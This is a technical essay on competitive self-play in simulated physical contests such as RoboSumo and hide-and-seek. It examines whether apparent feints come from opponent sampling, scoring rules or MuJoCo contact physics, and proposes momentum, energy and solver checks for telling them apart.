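A hesitation can fool a charging wrestler only if the charger notices that its opponent has slowed down. This takes memory, which the wrestlers' recurrent (LSTM) networks provided. Earlier runs without memory had gone poorly. Memory may also help the hesitating wrestler, which has to judge whether the charge has already begun.

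The training method probably favoured short memories. Bansal and colleagues passed error signals back through only 10 time steps when they trained the recurrent networks. That is long enough for a network to learn to notice that an opponent is slowing down, but it gives little direct training in remembering that the opponent faked a stumble 100 steps ago, so a wrestler might fall for the same trick twice in one bout.

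Some tactics that depend on an opponent do not require memory. The racing drones learned to block using networks without memory, but their inputs included the rival's velocity. A network without memory could also respond to a misleading posture, such as a lean, because the posture is visible in a single time step. Bansal and colleagues reported no figures for their early runs without memory, and those runs may have failed for reasons unrelated to tricks, such as poor balance.

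### Which opponents an agent trains against

For an agent to learn a trick, its opponent must also fall for it often enough during training. When Bansal and colleagues trained ants in Run to Goal against only the latest version of their opponent, one ant gained an early lead and the other never recovered. The weaker ant then had little chance to learn from close contests, and the stronger one could win without learning anything subtle. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more balanced.

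Bansal and colleagues trained four sumo agents that differed only in how far back their opponents came from. In training round v, each bout's opponent came from a random round between δv and v. With δ = 1 the agent met only the latest version, with δ = 0.5 any version from the later half of training so far, and with δ = 0 any version at all. The four agents then fought each other. The researchers averaged the results over 30 points in training, 100 rounds apart and all after round 3000, using 800 bouts for each win rate.

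| Opponents during training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Last fifth of training (δ = 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Later half of training (δ = 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Humanoids trained against only the latest opponent had an expected win rate of 0.25, compared with 0.63 for those trained against opponents from the later half of training. Humanoids trained against the whole history lost about as often as those trained against only the latest version. Ants did best with the whole history, at 0.50 compared with 0.34 for only the latest opponent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the bodies explain the difference. An untrained ant moving at random in a small ring is still a reasonable opponent, while an untrained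 humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns almost nothing.

An important weakness of the experiment is that the 30 measurements for each setting appear to come from a single training run, so they track that run's development without showing how much runs vary. Since different random starts often led to different behaviour, some of the gap between 0.25 and 0.63 may be due to chance. However, later work, including *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found an effect in the same direction. In that study, simulated boxers trained against all past opponents won 62.35% of bouts against boxers trained against only the latest one.

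The choice of training opponents affects how long a trick lasts. Fighters that train only against the latest opponent can cycle through the same strategies. A sidestep beats a charge, so charging disappears. The sidestep then earns no reward and fades, and charging starts to work again. An observer who looks at one moment in this cycle may see a polished trick that would be gone a few hundred rounds later. Training against a pool of past opponents makes the sidestep more likely to persist, because some of them still charge.

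### Habits fitted to one partner

Training against past opponents does not solve the whole problem, because they all come from the same training run. Bansal and colleagues found that after very long training, agents did well against their usual opponents but poorly against others, such as agents trained from a different random start. Win rates also swung during training as each fighter adapted to the other's latest changes. OpenAI said in its announcement that the agents had learned policies tailored to specific opponents and failed against new ones.

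As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues trained several policies together. They tested this with a pool of three sumo policies, drawing each bout's opponent at random from the current and past versions of all three. For comparison, they trained three other policies separately by ordinary self-play. They picked the policy with the highest recent training reward from each group and had the two fight 800 games at successive points in training. The policy from the pool did significantly better than the one trained alone when both controlled humanoids, but the two performed about equally as ants, perhaps because ants from different runs behave too similarly for variety to help.

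Both finalists in this test met an unfamiliar opponent, so the humanoid result fits the claim that training with a single partner produces narrow skills. But it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from handling unfamiliar opponents better. Bansal and colleagues mention another possible reason for the difference, which is that a policy trained alone can get stuck with a poor style of fighting.

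A trick that an agent learned against one partner may therefore work only against that partner. The wrestler's sidestep might succeed only because this charger speeds up when its opponent slows down. A charger from another run might have learned to wait, and the same hesitation would gain nothing. The sidestep could still meet all four conditions for a feint in bouts against the first charger, but that would not show a general skill at feinting. If it beat many separately trained opponents, it would be more likely to depend on something they share, such as the momentum of a charging body, though their common training method could also have given them the same flaw.

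Results from training won't reveal this kind of narrowness. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), a study of agents competing in a simple grid game, an agent's win rate against a randomly moving opponent collapsed, but its win rate against its training partner did not reflect this. Replacing the partner with a random opponent in 20% of games prevented the collapse.

The same thing can happen in physical contests. On one track, a drone that Pasumarti and colleagues had trained by competition raced a rival that flew badly outside the simulator and lost to every other opponent. All three races were draws. The competition-trained drone crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start, apparently because the rival's erratic flying was unlike anything in its training. A judge who saw only those races might mistake the rival's bad flying for a clever tactic to disrupt its opponent.

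Agents can also overfit to the arena they train in. Kickers that always trained with the ball in the same place learned to kick only from there, while large random changes from the start of training prevented them from learning to kick at all. Bansal and colleagues solved this by increasing the variation gradually. A sidestep learned in a ring of one size could similarly fail in a ring of another size, because it depends on where the edge is.

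### Larger pools and fictitious play

Researchers have since tried to make opponents more varied. In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), RoboSumo ants trained in populations of four and eight did better than ants trained against random past opponents, and the larger population helped more. In the 2017 work, a pool of three had made little difference to ants, although the later ants started by imitating trained agents. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) describes a team that trained three agents with different playing styles, then used saved copies of them as the first opponents for a new agent. Varied styles matter for feints because a fighter that has met both opponents that charge and opponents that wait can't rely on every opponent to charge.

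Fictitious play, an older idea from game theory, gives this approach a more precise goal. Each player finds the best response to the average of its opponent's play so far, then mixes that response into its own average. The tenth response counts for one tenth of the new average, so one recent change by the opponent has a limited effect. Under certain conditions, the averages approach an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. To survive this process, a hesitation would have to work against a mixture of opponents, some of which had already learned to wait.

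*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents trained against an average of past opponents waste time on those that are much too weak or too strong. Prioritised versions of the method select more challenging opponents more often, which may also remove easily fooled chargers from training sooner.

Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) point out in *DiffFP* that the 2017 sampling method resembles fictitious play. They also note that Bansal and colleagues did not measure exploitability, which is how much a player could gain by switching to its best response. Measuring it for the sidestep would mean training a new charger specifically to beat that wrestler and comparing its results with the old charger's. In a physical contest, such a test can only give a minimum, because a better-trained challenger might gain more.

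The same paper contains a clearer case of a misleading move than most of the recent work on physical contests. Two simulated particles had to reach a hidden target without revealing it to an adversary, and one learned to act as a decoy while the other went to the target. The pair won 75 to 79 of 100 games against adversaries trained with three other methods. These wins suggest that the tactics worked on unfamiliar opponents, although no test measured how the pair did without the decoy. The result is weak evidence about wrestlers rewarded only for winning, because the particles had no limbs or balance to control and the task called for misleading the adversary. Karthikeyan and Pant also found that, in a racing game, agents trained with standard methods tended to overfit to specific opponents even with large populations of adversaries.

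The closest recent work to the sumo experiments is by Rho and colleagues, who trained simulated ants to wrestle and fence and simulated humanoids to box. Each agent fought its latest saved copy in 60–80% of bouts and older copies in the rest. They then tested the final policies against copies saved throughout training, with 1,000 games per pairing in each of three runs. The final policies won or drew more than half of the games against every copy. Four people each played five games against the final sumo ant and won 2 of the 20.

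Rho and colleagues conclude that the agents improved against the whole pool instead of overfitting to one saved copy. The results support that, but all the copies an agent faced came from its own training run. If every copy charged at hesitant opponents, a sidestep fitted to that habit would do well against the whole pool. The human games are a better check because people don't share the ant's training history, but there were only 20, and nobody reported which moves won them.

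## Checking the rules and the scoring

A trick that looks like a feint may work because of the rules for ending a bout and how each ending is scored. An experimenter can test this explanation first because it requires only the contest's code and some saved bouts to begin with, and no training. The experimenter lists every event that can end a bout and the points each fighter then gets, and checks whether the suspect move changes the fight or only the result that the code records.

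### Two rules for an untouched fall

The published description of the 2017 sumo contest does not specify the result when a wrestler trips over its own feet. According to a footnote in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the contest ended in a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues, who trained agents to beat the fighters that OpenAI had released, changed the rule so that a wrestler wins by remaining standing after the other has fallen. They did this because they were studying attackers that win through what the opponent observes, and such an attacker may never touch its opponent.

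Suppose one wrestler charges at another, the other steps aside before any contact, and the charging wrestler trips and falls. Under the original rule, the bout is a draw and both wrestlers lose 1000 points. Under the changed rule, the same movements result in a win for the wrestler that stepped aside.

| Ending | Original rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A wrestler falls after the other has touched it | The other wins | The other wins if still standing |
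| A wrestler falls before the other has touched it | Draw | The other wins if still standing |
| Time runs out | Draw | Draw |

This matters for the sidestep at the edge of the ring, because under the original rule a wrestler that dodges without touching the charger gains nothing when the charger falls. The dodge can earn a win only if the two touched earlier in the bout, or if the charger leaves the ring and the code treats exits without contact differently from falls without contact. Gleave and colleagues mention only falls. If exits without contact were also draws, training would have favoured wrestlers that brush against the charger before stepping aside, and an observer could easily mistake the brush for part of a feint.

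The word "standing" needs checking too. One of Gleave's attackers knelt in the middle of the ring and still won, although kneeling would lose a human sumo bout at once. The code may measure the body's height and ignore its posture. Bansal and colleagues counted a humanoid as fallen in their wind test only when its body dropped to a height of 0.5 or less, while the standing bonus in early training required a height of 1.0. If the sumo contest uses the 0.5 threshold, a kneeling humanoid can stay above it.

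RoboSumo has a similar name but different conditions. Wang and colleagues write that a fighter wins by pushing its opponent off a square arena, and they do not mention falls. Win rates from these contests cannot be pooled, even for identical bodies, because the same fall may count as a win, a draw or nothing.

### Attacks that mostly produced draws

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) has the best numbers on draws. It compares how well several adversarial policies, each trained only to beat one frozen opponent, do against the fighters from 2017. In the paper's own method, an extra network learns to imitate the opponent, and the attacker receives its prediction of what the opponent will do next. In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to keep the attacker's reward low. The table gives the attacker's results as percentages of 1000 bouts.

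| Attacker | Humanoid sumo, wins | Humanoid sumo, wins plus draws | Ant sumo, wins | Ant sumo, wins plus draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained opponent from 2017 | 7 | 7 | 39 | 56 |
| Gleave and colleagues' method | 22 | 61 | 10 | 41 |
| A later method by Guo and colleagues | 36 | 77 | 2 | 81 |
| Bui and colleagues' method | 73 | 88 | 2 | 81 |
| The same with the enhanced imitator | 72 | 87 | 3 | 80 |

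In ant sumo, the last three attackers almost never won, but most of their bouts were draws, so they avoided defeat about 80% of the time. They did far worse than the ordinary opponent on wins alone, but much better when draws were counted with wins. The attacks did hurt the frozen ant, whose wins fell from 44% to about 20%.

Bui and colleagues blame the contest for the draws, because the ant under attack has a high chance of reaching one "by just jumping to the ground" without touching its opponent. They say this pushed their attackers towards draws in training. The ant's policy was frozen, so it cannot have learned to fall in response to these attackers. Under Gleave's rule, each of those falls would have been a win for an attacker still on its feet. The attacker that won 2% of its bouts could then have won between 2% and 81%, depending on how many of its draws were falls of this kind.

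Bui and colleagues say they used the same experimental settings as Gleave and colleagues, but a fall without contact counts as a draw in their account and as a win in Gleave's. This may be because they ran the original contest code with Gleave's training settings. Whatever the reason, the row for Gleave's method in sumo is not a straightforward repeat of Gleave's experiment.

The attackers' training reward probably also encouraged draws. Gleave and colleagues gave their attackers a negative reward for a draw as well as for a defeat, but Guo's method and both of Bui's maximise the attacker's reward minus the opponent's. With the original sumo rewards, that difference is 2000 for a win, −2000 for a defeat and 0 for a draw, because each fighter loses 1000 points in a draw.

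To see the effect, imagine an attacker that can either settle for a certain draw or gamble on an attack that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. Ignoring the discount on later rewards:

- With the original payments, the gamble is worth 2000p − 1000 and the draw −1000, so any chance of winning justifies the gamble.
- With RoboSumo's payments, the gamble is worth 4000p − 2000 and the draw −1000, so p must exceed 25%.
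- With the difference between the two rewards, the gamble is worth 4000p − 2000 and the draw 0, so p must exceed 50%.

Under the original rewards, a losing wrestler therefore gains nothing from a fall that secures a draw, but it does gain under either of the others. The ant results fit this account, since the three methods that use the difference drew 77–79% of their bouts and Gleave's drew 31%. The humanoid results fit it less well, since Gleave's method drew 39%, about as often as Guo's and more often than either of Bui's.

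Training the fighters further did not remove the draws in ant sumo. Bui and colleagues retrained the frozen ant against each kind of attacker, then matched it against their enhanced attacker. The retrained ants won 17–20% of bouts and won or drew 96–97%, nearly the same as the original ant. Among humanoids, counting draws changed which retrained wrestler ranked higher. A wrestler retrained against the enhanced attacker won 41% and won or drew 91%, while one retrained against the simpler attacker won 51% and won or drew 84%.

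Some researchers do not count draws. Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that one can obtain the opponent's win rate by subtracting the attacker's from 100%, although one of their two games, a version of Pong, ends in a tie when time runs out. For the ant whose attacker won 2% of bouts, this subtraction would give a win rate of 98%, but the ant won only 19%. Gleave and colleagues did better by publishing wins, losses and ties separately for every pairing.

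However, scoring does not explain every disagreement between papers. In You Shall Not Pass, which has no draws, Gleave and colleagues reported an attacker that won 86% of bouts, while Wu and colleagues found that the same method levelled off just above 50%. Wu's figure is an average over eight training runs, while Gleave's attacker was the best of five. Wu and colleagues themselves attribute the gap to the choice of initial states.

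### Bonuses that repair a contest

In Kick and Defend, the defender gets a 500-point bonus for touching the ball and another for still standing. The designers added these bonuses to fix a scoring rule that had not reliably rewarded good play. They did not describe how defenders had played before, but the bonuses suggest that defenders had been keeping the ball out without touching it, falling over, or both.

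Gleave's experiments used a plain win-or-lose reward, which let attackers in the defender's and blocker's roles win without ever standing up. Under the 2017 reward scheme, a defender on the floor would have lost only the standing bonus, but the blocker would have received no reward for the 86% of bouts it won.

Such a patch can also create new incentives. Suppose a shot is going wide and the defender is on its feet. If it leaves the ball alone, it gets 1500 points. If it touches the ball and stays up, it gets 2000, unless it deflects the ball into its own goal and loses 1000. Touching the ball gives a higher average score as long as the chance of an own goal is below one in six, and on video the needless touch would look like keen defending.

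The standing bonus makes diving less attractive. An upright save with a touch earns 2000 points and a diving one 1500, so diving is worthwhile only if it makes a save at least 1.2 times as likely. A defender that stops half of all shots while upright should stay upright even if diving would stop 58%. A defender that stays upright when the kicker moves from side to side may therefore be protecting its bonus, so staying upright doesn't show that it recognized the fake.

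The bonuses also mean that the game is no longer zero-sum. If the shuffle makes the defender fall over but the ball stays out, the defender loses 500 points and the kicker gets the same −1000 as for any other miss. An experimenter who measured the shuffle by the defender's reward would count this as a success, so goals are a better measure.

Rule changes often need further correction. RoboCup (2024), which runs a long-standing robot football competition, doubled the distance limits within which a simulated goalkeeper can catch the ball, because the catch command introduced the year before had proved too strict. The organisers also warned that the constants in the new rules might change again before the competition, or during it if all the teams agreed. Two matches played a day apart could fall under different rules, so every saved bout needs a record of the version used.

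Penalties can also encourage the wrong behaviour. The Farama Foundation's documentation for a driving simulator forbids negative rewards because an agent might crash on purpose to end an episode before it loses more points. Early training in humanoid sumo had a similar weakness. The exploration reward penalised every step below standing height while the penalty for defeat was still small, so a quick fall could have lost an agent fewer points than a long struggle to get up.

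### Rescoring saved bouts and retraining

The written descriptions leave out enough detail that the check has to start with the code. OpenAI has archived its release and no longer updates it. The introductory notes cover installation, the trained policies and the commands for running each contest, but not the ending conditions, which have to be found in the program for each contest. For sumo, a reader would need to look up the height that counts as a fall, whether any brush of a leg counts as a touch, what happens when a wrestler leaves the ring without being touched, and which result the code records if both wrestlers fall in the same time step.

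OpenAI tested the code with Python 3.6 and version 1.31 of the MuJoCo engine. Those versions are best for the check, because a newer engine could change the physics at the same time as the rule changes.

The next step is to save many bouts and score each under several rules. For sumo, the record should include each body's height and distance from the edge, and the times of the first touch, any fall and any exit. The simulation should also run briefly after the official end to show whether the wrestler that won by standing would have fallen a moment later, or whether the fallen one could have got up.

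In a made-up example, a wrestler sidesteps in 1000 saved bouts. Its charging opponent falls untouched in 500 of them, falls after an earlier touch in 200, and wins the other 300. The wrestler wins 20% and draws 50% under the original rule, but wins 70% when the bouts are rescored under Gleave's rule. If it wins half of its other bouts under both rules, the sidestep appears to lower its win rate under the original rule and raise it under Gleave's. Reporting wins, draws and defeats separately shows why, which a single combined score would hide.

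The same bouts can test whether the kneeling wrestler is exploiting the rules. If raising the height threshold for a fall from 0.5 to 1.0 turned most of its wins into defeats, kneeling would be at least partly a rule exploit. If the results hardly changed, the kneeling would need another explanation.

Rescoring is limited because the fighters learned under the old rule and would probably behave differently under the new one. The last step is therefore to retrain them with the corrected rule and see whether the move comes back. This takes much more computation than rescoring. Gleave and colleagues needed about 8 hours on four processor cores to train one attacker for 20 million time steps, and the original fighters had trained for between 680 and 1360 million. At the same pace, retraining would take roughly 11 to 23 days per fighter. Retraining only the suspect wrestler against the frozen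 charger takes less computation and tests whether the move still helps it win against that one opponent.

Behaviour varies between training runs, so one retrained wrestler is not enough to show that a new rule removed a move. Suppose a sidestep appears in one run out of five under the old rule. Even if the new rule had no effect, five new runs would all lack the sidestep about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and it would take 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The experimenter should also repeat training under the old rule the same number of times to learn how common the move was.

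If wrestlers trained under the corrected rule still learn the sidestep, the old scoring was not necessary for it. If the sidestep disappears across many runs, it was probably rewarded because of the old rule, but the charger may still have been fooled. A false signal that draws a charge could lead to a win under the old rule and only a worthless draw under the corrected one. Training under the corrected rule would then eliminate the move, however well it deceived the opponent.

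## Checking the physics engine

A sidestep can follow the contest's rules but win only because the simulated floor has too little friction, or because the engine throws two overlapping bodies apart. To look for such exploits, an experimenter has to know how the engine handles contact, because many of the engine's approximations are in that part.

### How the engine moves the bodies

At each time step, MuJoCo converts the forces on the bodies into accelerations and moves everything forward by a short interval h. In the basic form of this update, which MuJoCo's *Computation* sets out,

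- new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration
- new position = old position + h × new velocity

The engine treats acceleration as constant during each time step. It detects contacts only once per step, so with a step of h = 0.01 s, a foot moving at 5 m/s travels 5 cm between detections.

Contact forces are the hardest part of the calculation. If bodies could not overlap at all, the force between them would jump from zero to its full value when they touched, and computing friction exactly can then take a very long time. MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart roughly as a damped spring would. Its developers argue that this can be more realistic than treating them as perfectly hard, because all real materials deform.

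For one way of setting up a contact, MuJoCo's documentation gives the overlap of a body at rest as

r = a(1 − d)/k

where a is the acceleration the body would have without the contact, k is the stiffness, and d, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strictly the engine enforces the contact. With invented values of k = 2500 per second squared and d = 0.9, a body resting on the floor sinks in by 0.4 mm. If an opponent presses it down with four times its own weight, a is five times as large and the body sinks in by 2 mm. No floor or wall in such an engine is completely solid, and a fighter that pushes harder gets further in.

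Friction lets the floor push a foot sideways with a force of up to μ times the force pressing them together. The coefficient μ is also the slope at which a flat object starts to slip, about 27 degrees for μ = 0.5 and 45 degrees for μ = 1.0. The permitted forces form a cone, which MuJoCo by default replaces with a four-sided pyramid that fits inside it. A foot gets full grip in the directions of the pyramid's corners, but only about 71% (1/√2) of it halfway between them. *Rigid Collision Resolution*, part of the guide to another engine, Genesis, describes this dependence on direction as slight.

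These descriptions come from current documentation. Defaults may have changed since the version OpenAI used, so an experimenter should read the settings from the contest's own files.

### Free force and missing resistance

Errors in these calculations can give a fighter energy that no joint supplied. A body that spins fast can gain energy from the step-by-step update alone. In an example from MuJoCo's developers, the simulation of an ellipsoid rolling on a slope quickly breaks down under the engine's older update method. Contacts can also add energy, which *simulation stability*, a troubleshooting guide for the DART engine, lists among the causes of slow drift. The guide lists an overly large time step among the causes of speeds that grow without limit.

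MuJoCo also treats every surface as having recovered its shape before the next contact. On real soft ground, a foot that stamps twice quickly lands the second time in the dent left by the first. The simulated foot lands on an undented surface each time, so a fighter could learn a stamping rhythm that would give no advantage on a real mat.

Other errors remove resistance. One of MuJoCo's friction models slows a sliding foot but has no spring force to pull it back to where it stood, so a steady sideways load can make the foot creep along the floor. Contact forces may also be slightly wrong because the solver computes them by repeated approximation and usually stops before it reaches the exact answer.

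When positions or speeds become invalid or far too large, the engine resets the simulation and issues a warning. A reset might return a fighter that was about to lose to its starting position, so experimenters should count the warnings and leave any bout with a reset out of the win rates.

### What the hide-and-seek agents did

The best-known physics exploits in a contest between trained agents come from OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in MuJoCo. The hiders earned 1 point while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they got no reward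 for doing so.

The hiders found their first exploit in an early version of the game that had no outer boundary. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, reports that the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards indefinitely, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the playing area and added a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

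In the enclosed game, the hiders were building shelters from boxes after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them. After 380 million games in total, the seekers were taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box from the ramp, and riding it across the floor to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected no new tactics after the hiders learned to lock the ramps.

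The agents could "surf" on boxes in this way because their movement action applied a force directly to their round, legless bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. A seeker that stood on a box and held on to it could therefore move both itself and the box. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a single hider, though small teams often ran out of time.

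In the third exploit, hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the playing area at just the right angle, and it went through the wall, where the seekers could not reach it. In a blog post quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Baker and colleagues wrote that the hiders had learned to "abuse the contact physics of MuJoCo".

| Exploit | What made it possible | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Running away forever | The world had no boundary | Omission in the design of the game |
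| Surfing on boxes | Agents could push themselves without pushing against anything | Omission in the design of the agents' movement |
| Pushing ramps through walls | The wall did not resist strongly enough | Fault of contact physics |

Running away broke no law of mechanics, so it was a rule exploit. Surfing was a physics exploit, because a real person standing on a box cannot move it by pushing on themselves. But the engine correctly calculated the result of the force it was given, as any other engine would have. Dharna and colleagues describe surfing as exploiting a bug in the physics simulator, which doesn't fit the explanation they quote from Baker and colleagues, who attribute surfing to the movement action.

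The ramps' behavior suggests that the contact calculation was involved, although the published accounts don't give the exact mechanism. One likely explanation is that a hard push in a corner drove the ramp so deep into the wall that the shortest way out was on the far side, so the engine pushed it out there. The designers could still partly influence this through their choice of wall thickness, agent strength and time step length.

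The 2017 wrestlers moved only by the motors in their joints, so they should not have been able to surf. But the code could also apply outside forces to them, as it did when simulating wind to test their balance. An experimenter would have to confirm that no such force acts during ordinary bouts.

### Earlier cases

Researchers have been getting unexpected results from simulated worlds for decades. Baker and colleagues place their work in a tradition that includes Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved the bodies and behaviour of creatures together in a simulated three-dimensional world. Researchers in artificial evolution mostly shared stories of unexpected results informally until Lehman and colleagues collected them in 2020. In one story, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues present their own collection as a sequel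 to Lehman and colleagues' collection.

The sequel includes a case that bears directly on sumo. Batra and colleagues removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid's body dropped too low, and had their algorithm search for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself forward with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost always off the ground. Dharna and colleagues count this as an exploit of errors in the physics engine, but the account doesn't describe a specific error. A real robot with strong hips might be able to glide like this on a smooth floor, so a strange movement is a reason to check the physics engine but doesn't prove that the engine is wrong.

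### Energy and momentum

On level ground, two fighters have no source of energy except the motors in their joints and the height they start from. Their combined kinetic and potential energy therefore cannot rise during any part of a bout by more than the work their joints do in that time. To find this work, an experimenter multiplies the turning force at each joint by the joint's speed of rotation and the time step h, then adds the results over all joints and steps. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, the engine can record both energies itself, and instability generally comes with rising energy.

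Suppose a 40 kg wrestler accelerates from rest to 2 m/s without changing height or touching its opponent. It gains 80 joules of kinetic energy. If its joints did only 60 joules of work, at least 20 joules came from somewhere else. Overlapping contacts can store energy like a compressed spring, so the measurement should begin and end when the overlaps are small.

In *CompetEvo*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained simulated animals for sumo and Run to Goal. Without a preliminary stage of training, an eight-legged spider could learn to jump over its opponent in Run to Goal instead of confronting it. Huang and colleagues considered this beyond what ordinary players could do, and trained their agents to stay close to the ground. Comparing the work done by the spider's legs with the energy needed to jump that high would have shown whether the jump was an athletic move by a body with strong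 motors or whether the engine had supplied part of the energy.

An energy comparison can miss errors because real movement wastes energy. If a wrestler's joints do 200 joules of work and its body gains 80 joules, a faulty contact could have supplied another 20 joules without anyone noticing. The comparison also cannot detect a floor that grips too strongly, since a foot that doesn't slip loses no energy to friction.

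Momentum is a more reliable check. Joint forces act between parts of the same body and gravity acts straight down, so only the floor and the opponent can change a fighter's total horizontal momentum. The experimenter adds up the horizontal contact forces over time to get their impulse and compares it with the change in momentum. The two should agree apart from small numerical errors. The horizontal impulse from the floor should also never exceed the friction coefficient μ times the vertical impulse.

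This example uses invented numbers to illustrate both comparisons for box surfing. An agent and its box together weigh 20 kg and start at rest. The agent pushes itself forward with 100 newtons for half a second, while friction from the floor holds the box back with 40 newtons. They reach 1.5 m/s after travelling 0.375 m.

| | Horizontal momentum (kg·m/s) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's push on itself | +50 | +37.5 |
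| From the floor | −20 | −15 |
| Change in agent and box together | +30 | +22.5 |

The floor pushed backwards, yet the agent and the box moved forwards. A momentum check therefore reveals the exploit, because it finds 50 units of momentum that no contact can account for. An energy check reveals it only if the experimenter counts just the work done by joints as energy input, which is zero here because the agent has no joints. An experimenter who treated the push as the agent's motor would find that 37.5 joules went in, 15 were lost to friction and 22.5 remained, and would conclude that nothing was wrong.

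Checking momentum would be much less useful for the ramps. The wall resists the ramp too weakly, but the ramp's momentum still changes by exactly the impulse the wall applies, so the momentum sums still agree.

### Overlap and peak force

Logging how deeply simulated objects overlap can reveal a ramp passing through a wall. At each time step, the experimenter records the deepest overlap, the largest contact force and the body parts involved. The experimenter then compares these records with those from ordinary bouts without the suspect move. If a wrestler's sidestep regularly follows overlaps deeper than those in 99% of ordinary collisions, the engine may be pushing the wrestler sideways as it separates the overlapping bodies.

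As a ramp passes through a wall, the overlap would grow from a few millimetres to a large part of the wall's thickness. Box surfing would produce no unusual overlap, because the box rests on the floor and the agent rests on the box.

A large force is weak evidence of a simulator exploit unless the bodies overlap, because real heavy bodies also push hard on each other when they collide at speed. A large force is more suspicious if the bodies were barely moving towards each other beforehand.

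A very fast body can pass through a thin obstacle without the simulator recording an overlap, because the body is on one side at one step and on the other at the next. The experimenter should therefore also check whether any body part has crossed a solid surface between steps.

### Time step and solver

The length of the time step has no counterpart in the real world, so a real skill should not depend on it much. MuJoCo's developers call it perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust. A smaller step makes the simulation more accurate but slower. An experimenter can halve the step, replay the contest with the same frozen policies and see how often the move still works.

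When the physics timestep is halved, the agents must still choose actions as often as before in simulated time. A policy that chose a new action every five steps should now choose one every ten. Otherwise the wrestler would react twice as fast, and the test would measure the effect of faster reactions along with that of more accurate physics.

The experimenter has to compare success rates over many bouts, because a single bout replayed with a different time step soon diverges from the original. According to MuJoCo's documentation, small differences grow exponentially in many physical systems. With 800 bouts at each setting and a success rate near 50%, chance alone will often produce a gap of two or three percentage points, but rarely one above five.

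The policies also learned to balance under the old time step, so any change to it might make them perform worse. The experimenter can account for this by measuring how often the same wrestlers' other attacks succeed. If halving the time step cuts the sidestep's success rate from 60% to 20% while other attacks succeed as often as before, the sidestep probably relied on a numerical error. If all the attacks become less successful together, the wrestlers may just be balancing less well.

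The contact solver offers several more settings to vary:

- More rounds of approximation and a stricter stopping limit bring the contact forces closer to the exact answer. MuJoCo can also compare its result with an exact formula that runs the calculation backwards, and any difference shows that the solver stopped too early.
- Replacing the pyramid with a round cone gives a foot equal grip in all directions.
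- An extra pass suppresses creeping feet. But according to MuJoCo's documentation, this pass is an improvised correction that has caused instabilities in some models, so a move that disappears only under it has not clearly failed the test.
- Swapping the two fighters' places in the model can reveal an unfair solver. One of MuJoCo's methods, which used to be the default, updates forces one after another and can break the symmetry between bodies that should behave alike.

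Box surfing would still work with a shorter step or a better solver, which would only compute the effect of the agent's impossible push more accurately. The ramps would probably go through the wall less often with a shorter step, because the wall would start to push back sooner after contact. A trick that still works after these changes is unlikely to come from a numerical error, but the designers may have built an unrealistic force into the model.

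### Friction and the sidestep at the edge

Friction is a property of real floors, so changing it tests something different. By default, MuJoCo gives a contact the higher of the two surfaces' friction values. If the feet and the floor both have μ = 1.0, an experimenter has to lower both values to reduce the friction between them. Lowering only the floor's value to 0.5 changes nothing, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that a move doesn't depend on friction.

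A simple calculation shows how much friction could matter to the sumo sidestep. Imagine the charging wrestler as a solid block that slides towards the edge after its opponent has stepped aside. Friction slows it with a force of μmg, where m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The block stops once friction has used up its kinetic energy of ½mv². The mass cancels out, and the stopping distance is

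v²/(2μg)

At 2 m/s, the block slides 0.41 m before stopping if μ = 0.5 and 0.20 m if μ = 1.0. With 0.3 m of ring left, the sidestep works only if μ is below 0.68, so it works at μ = 0.5 but not at μ = 1.0.

Friction decides the result only when the charger's speed is between about 1.7 and 2.4 m/s. A slower charger would stay in the ring on either floor, and a faster one would leave it on either.

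The pyramidal friction cone can also change the result of a sidestep. With μ = 0.7, the block stops in 0.29 m if it slides towards a corner of the pyramid, but needs 0.41 m if it slides halfway between two corners. An agent making the same charge would therefore stay in the ring at one part of the edge and slide out at another. If recorded sidesteps succeed mainly in certain directions, the experimenter should repeat the bouts with the round cone.

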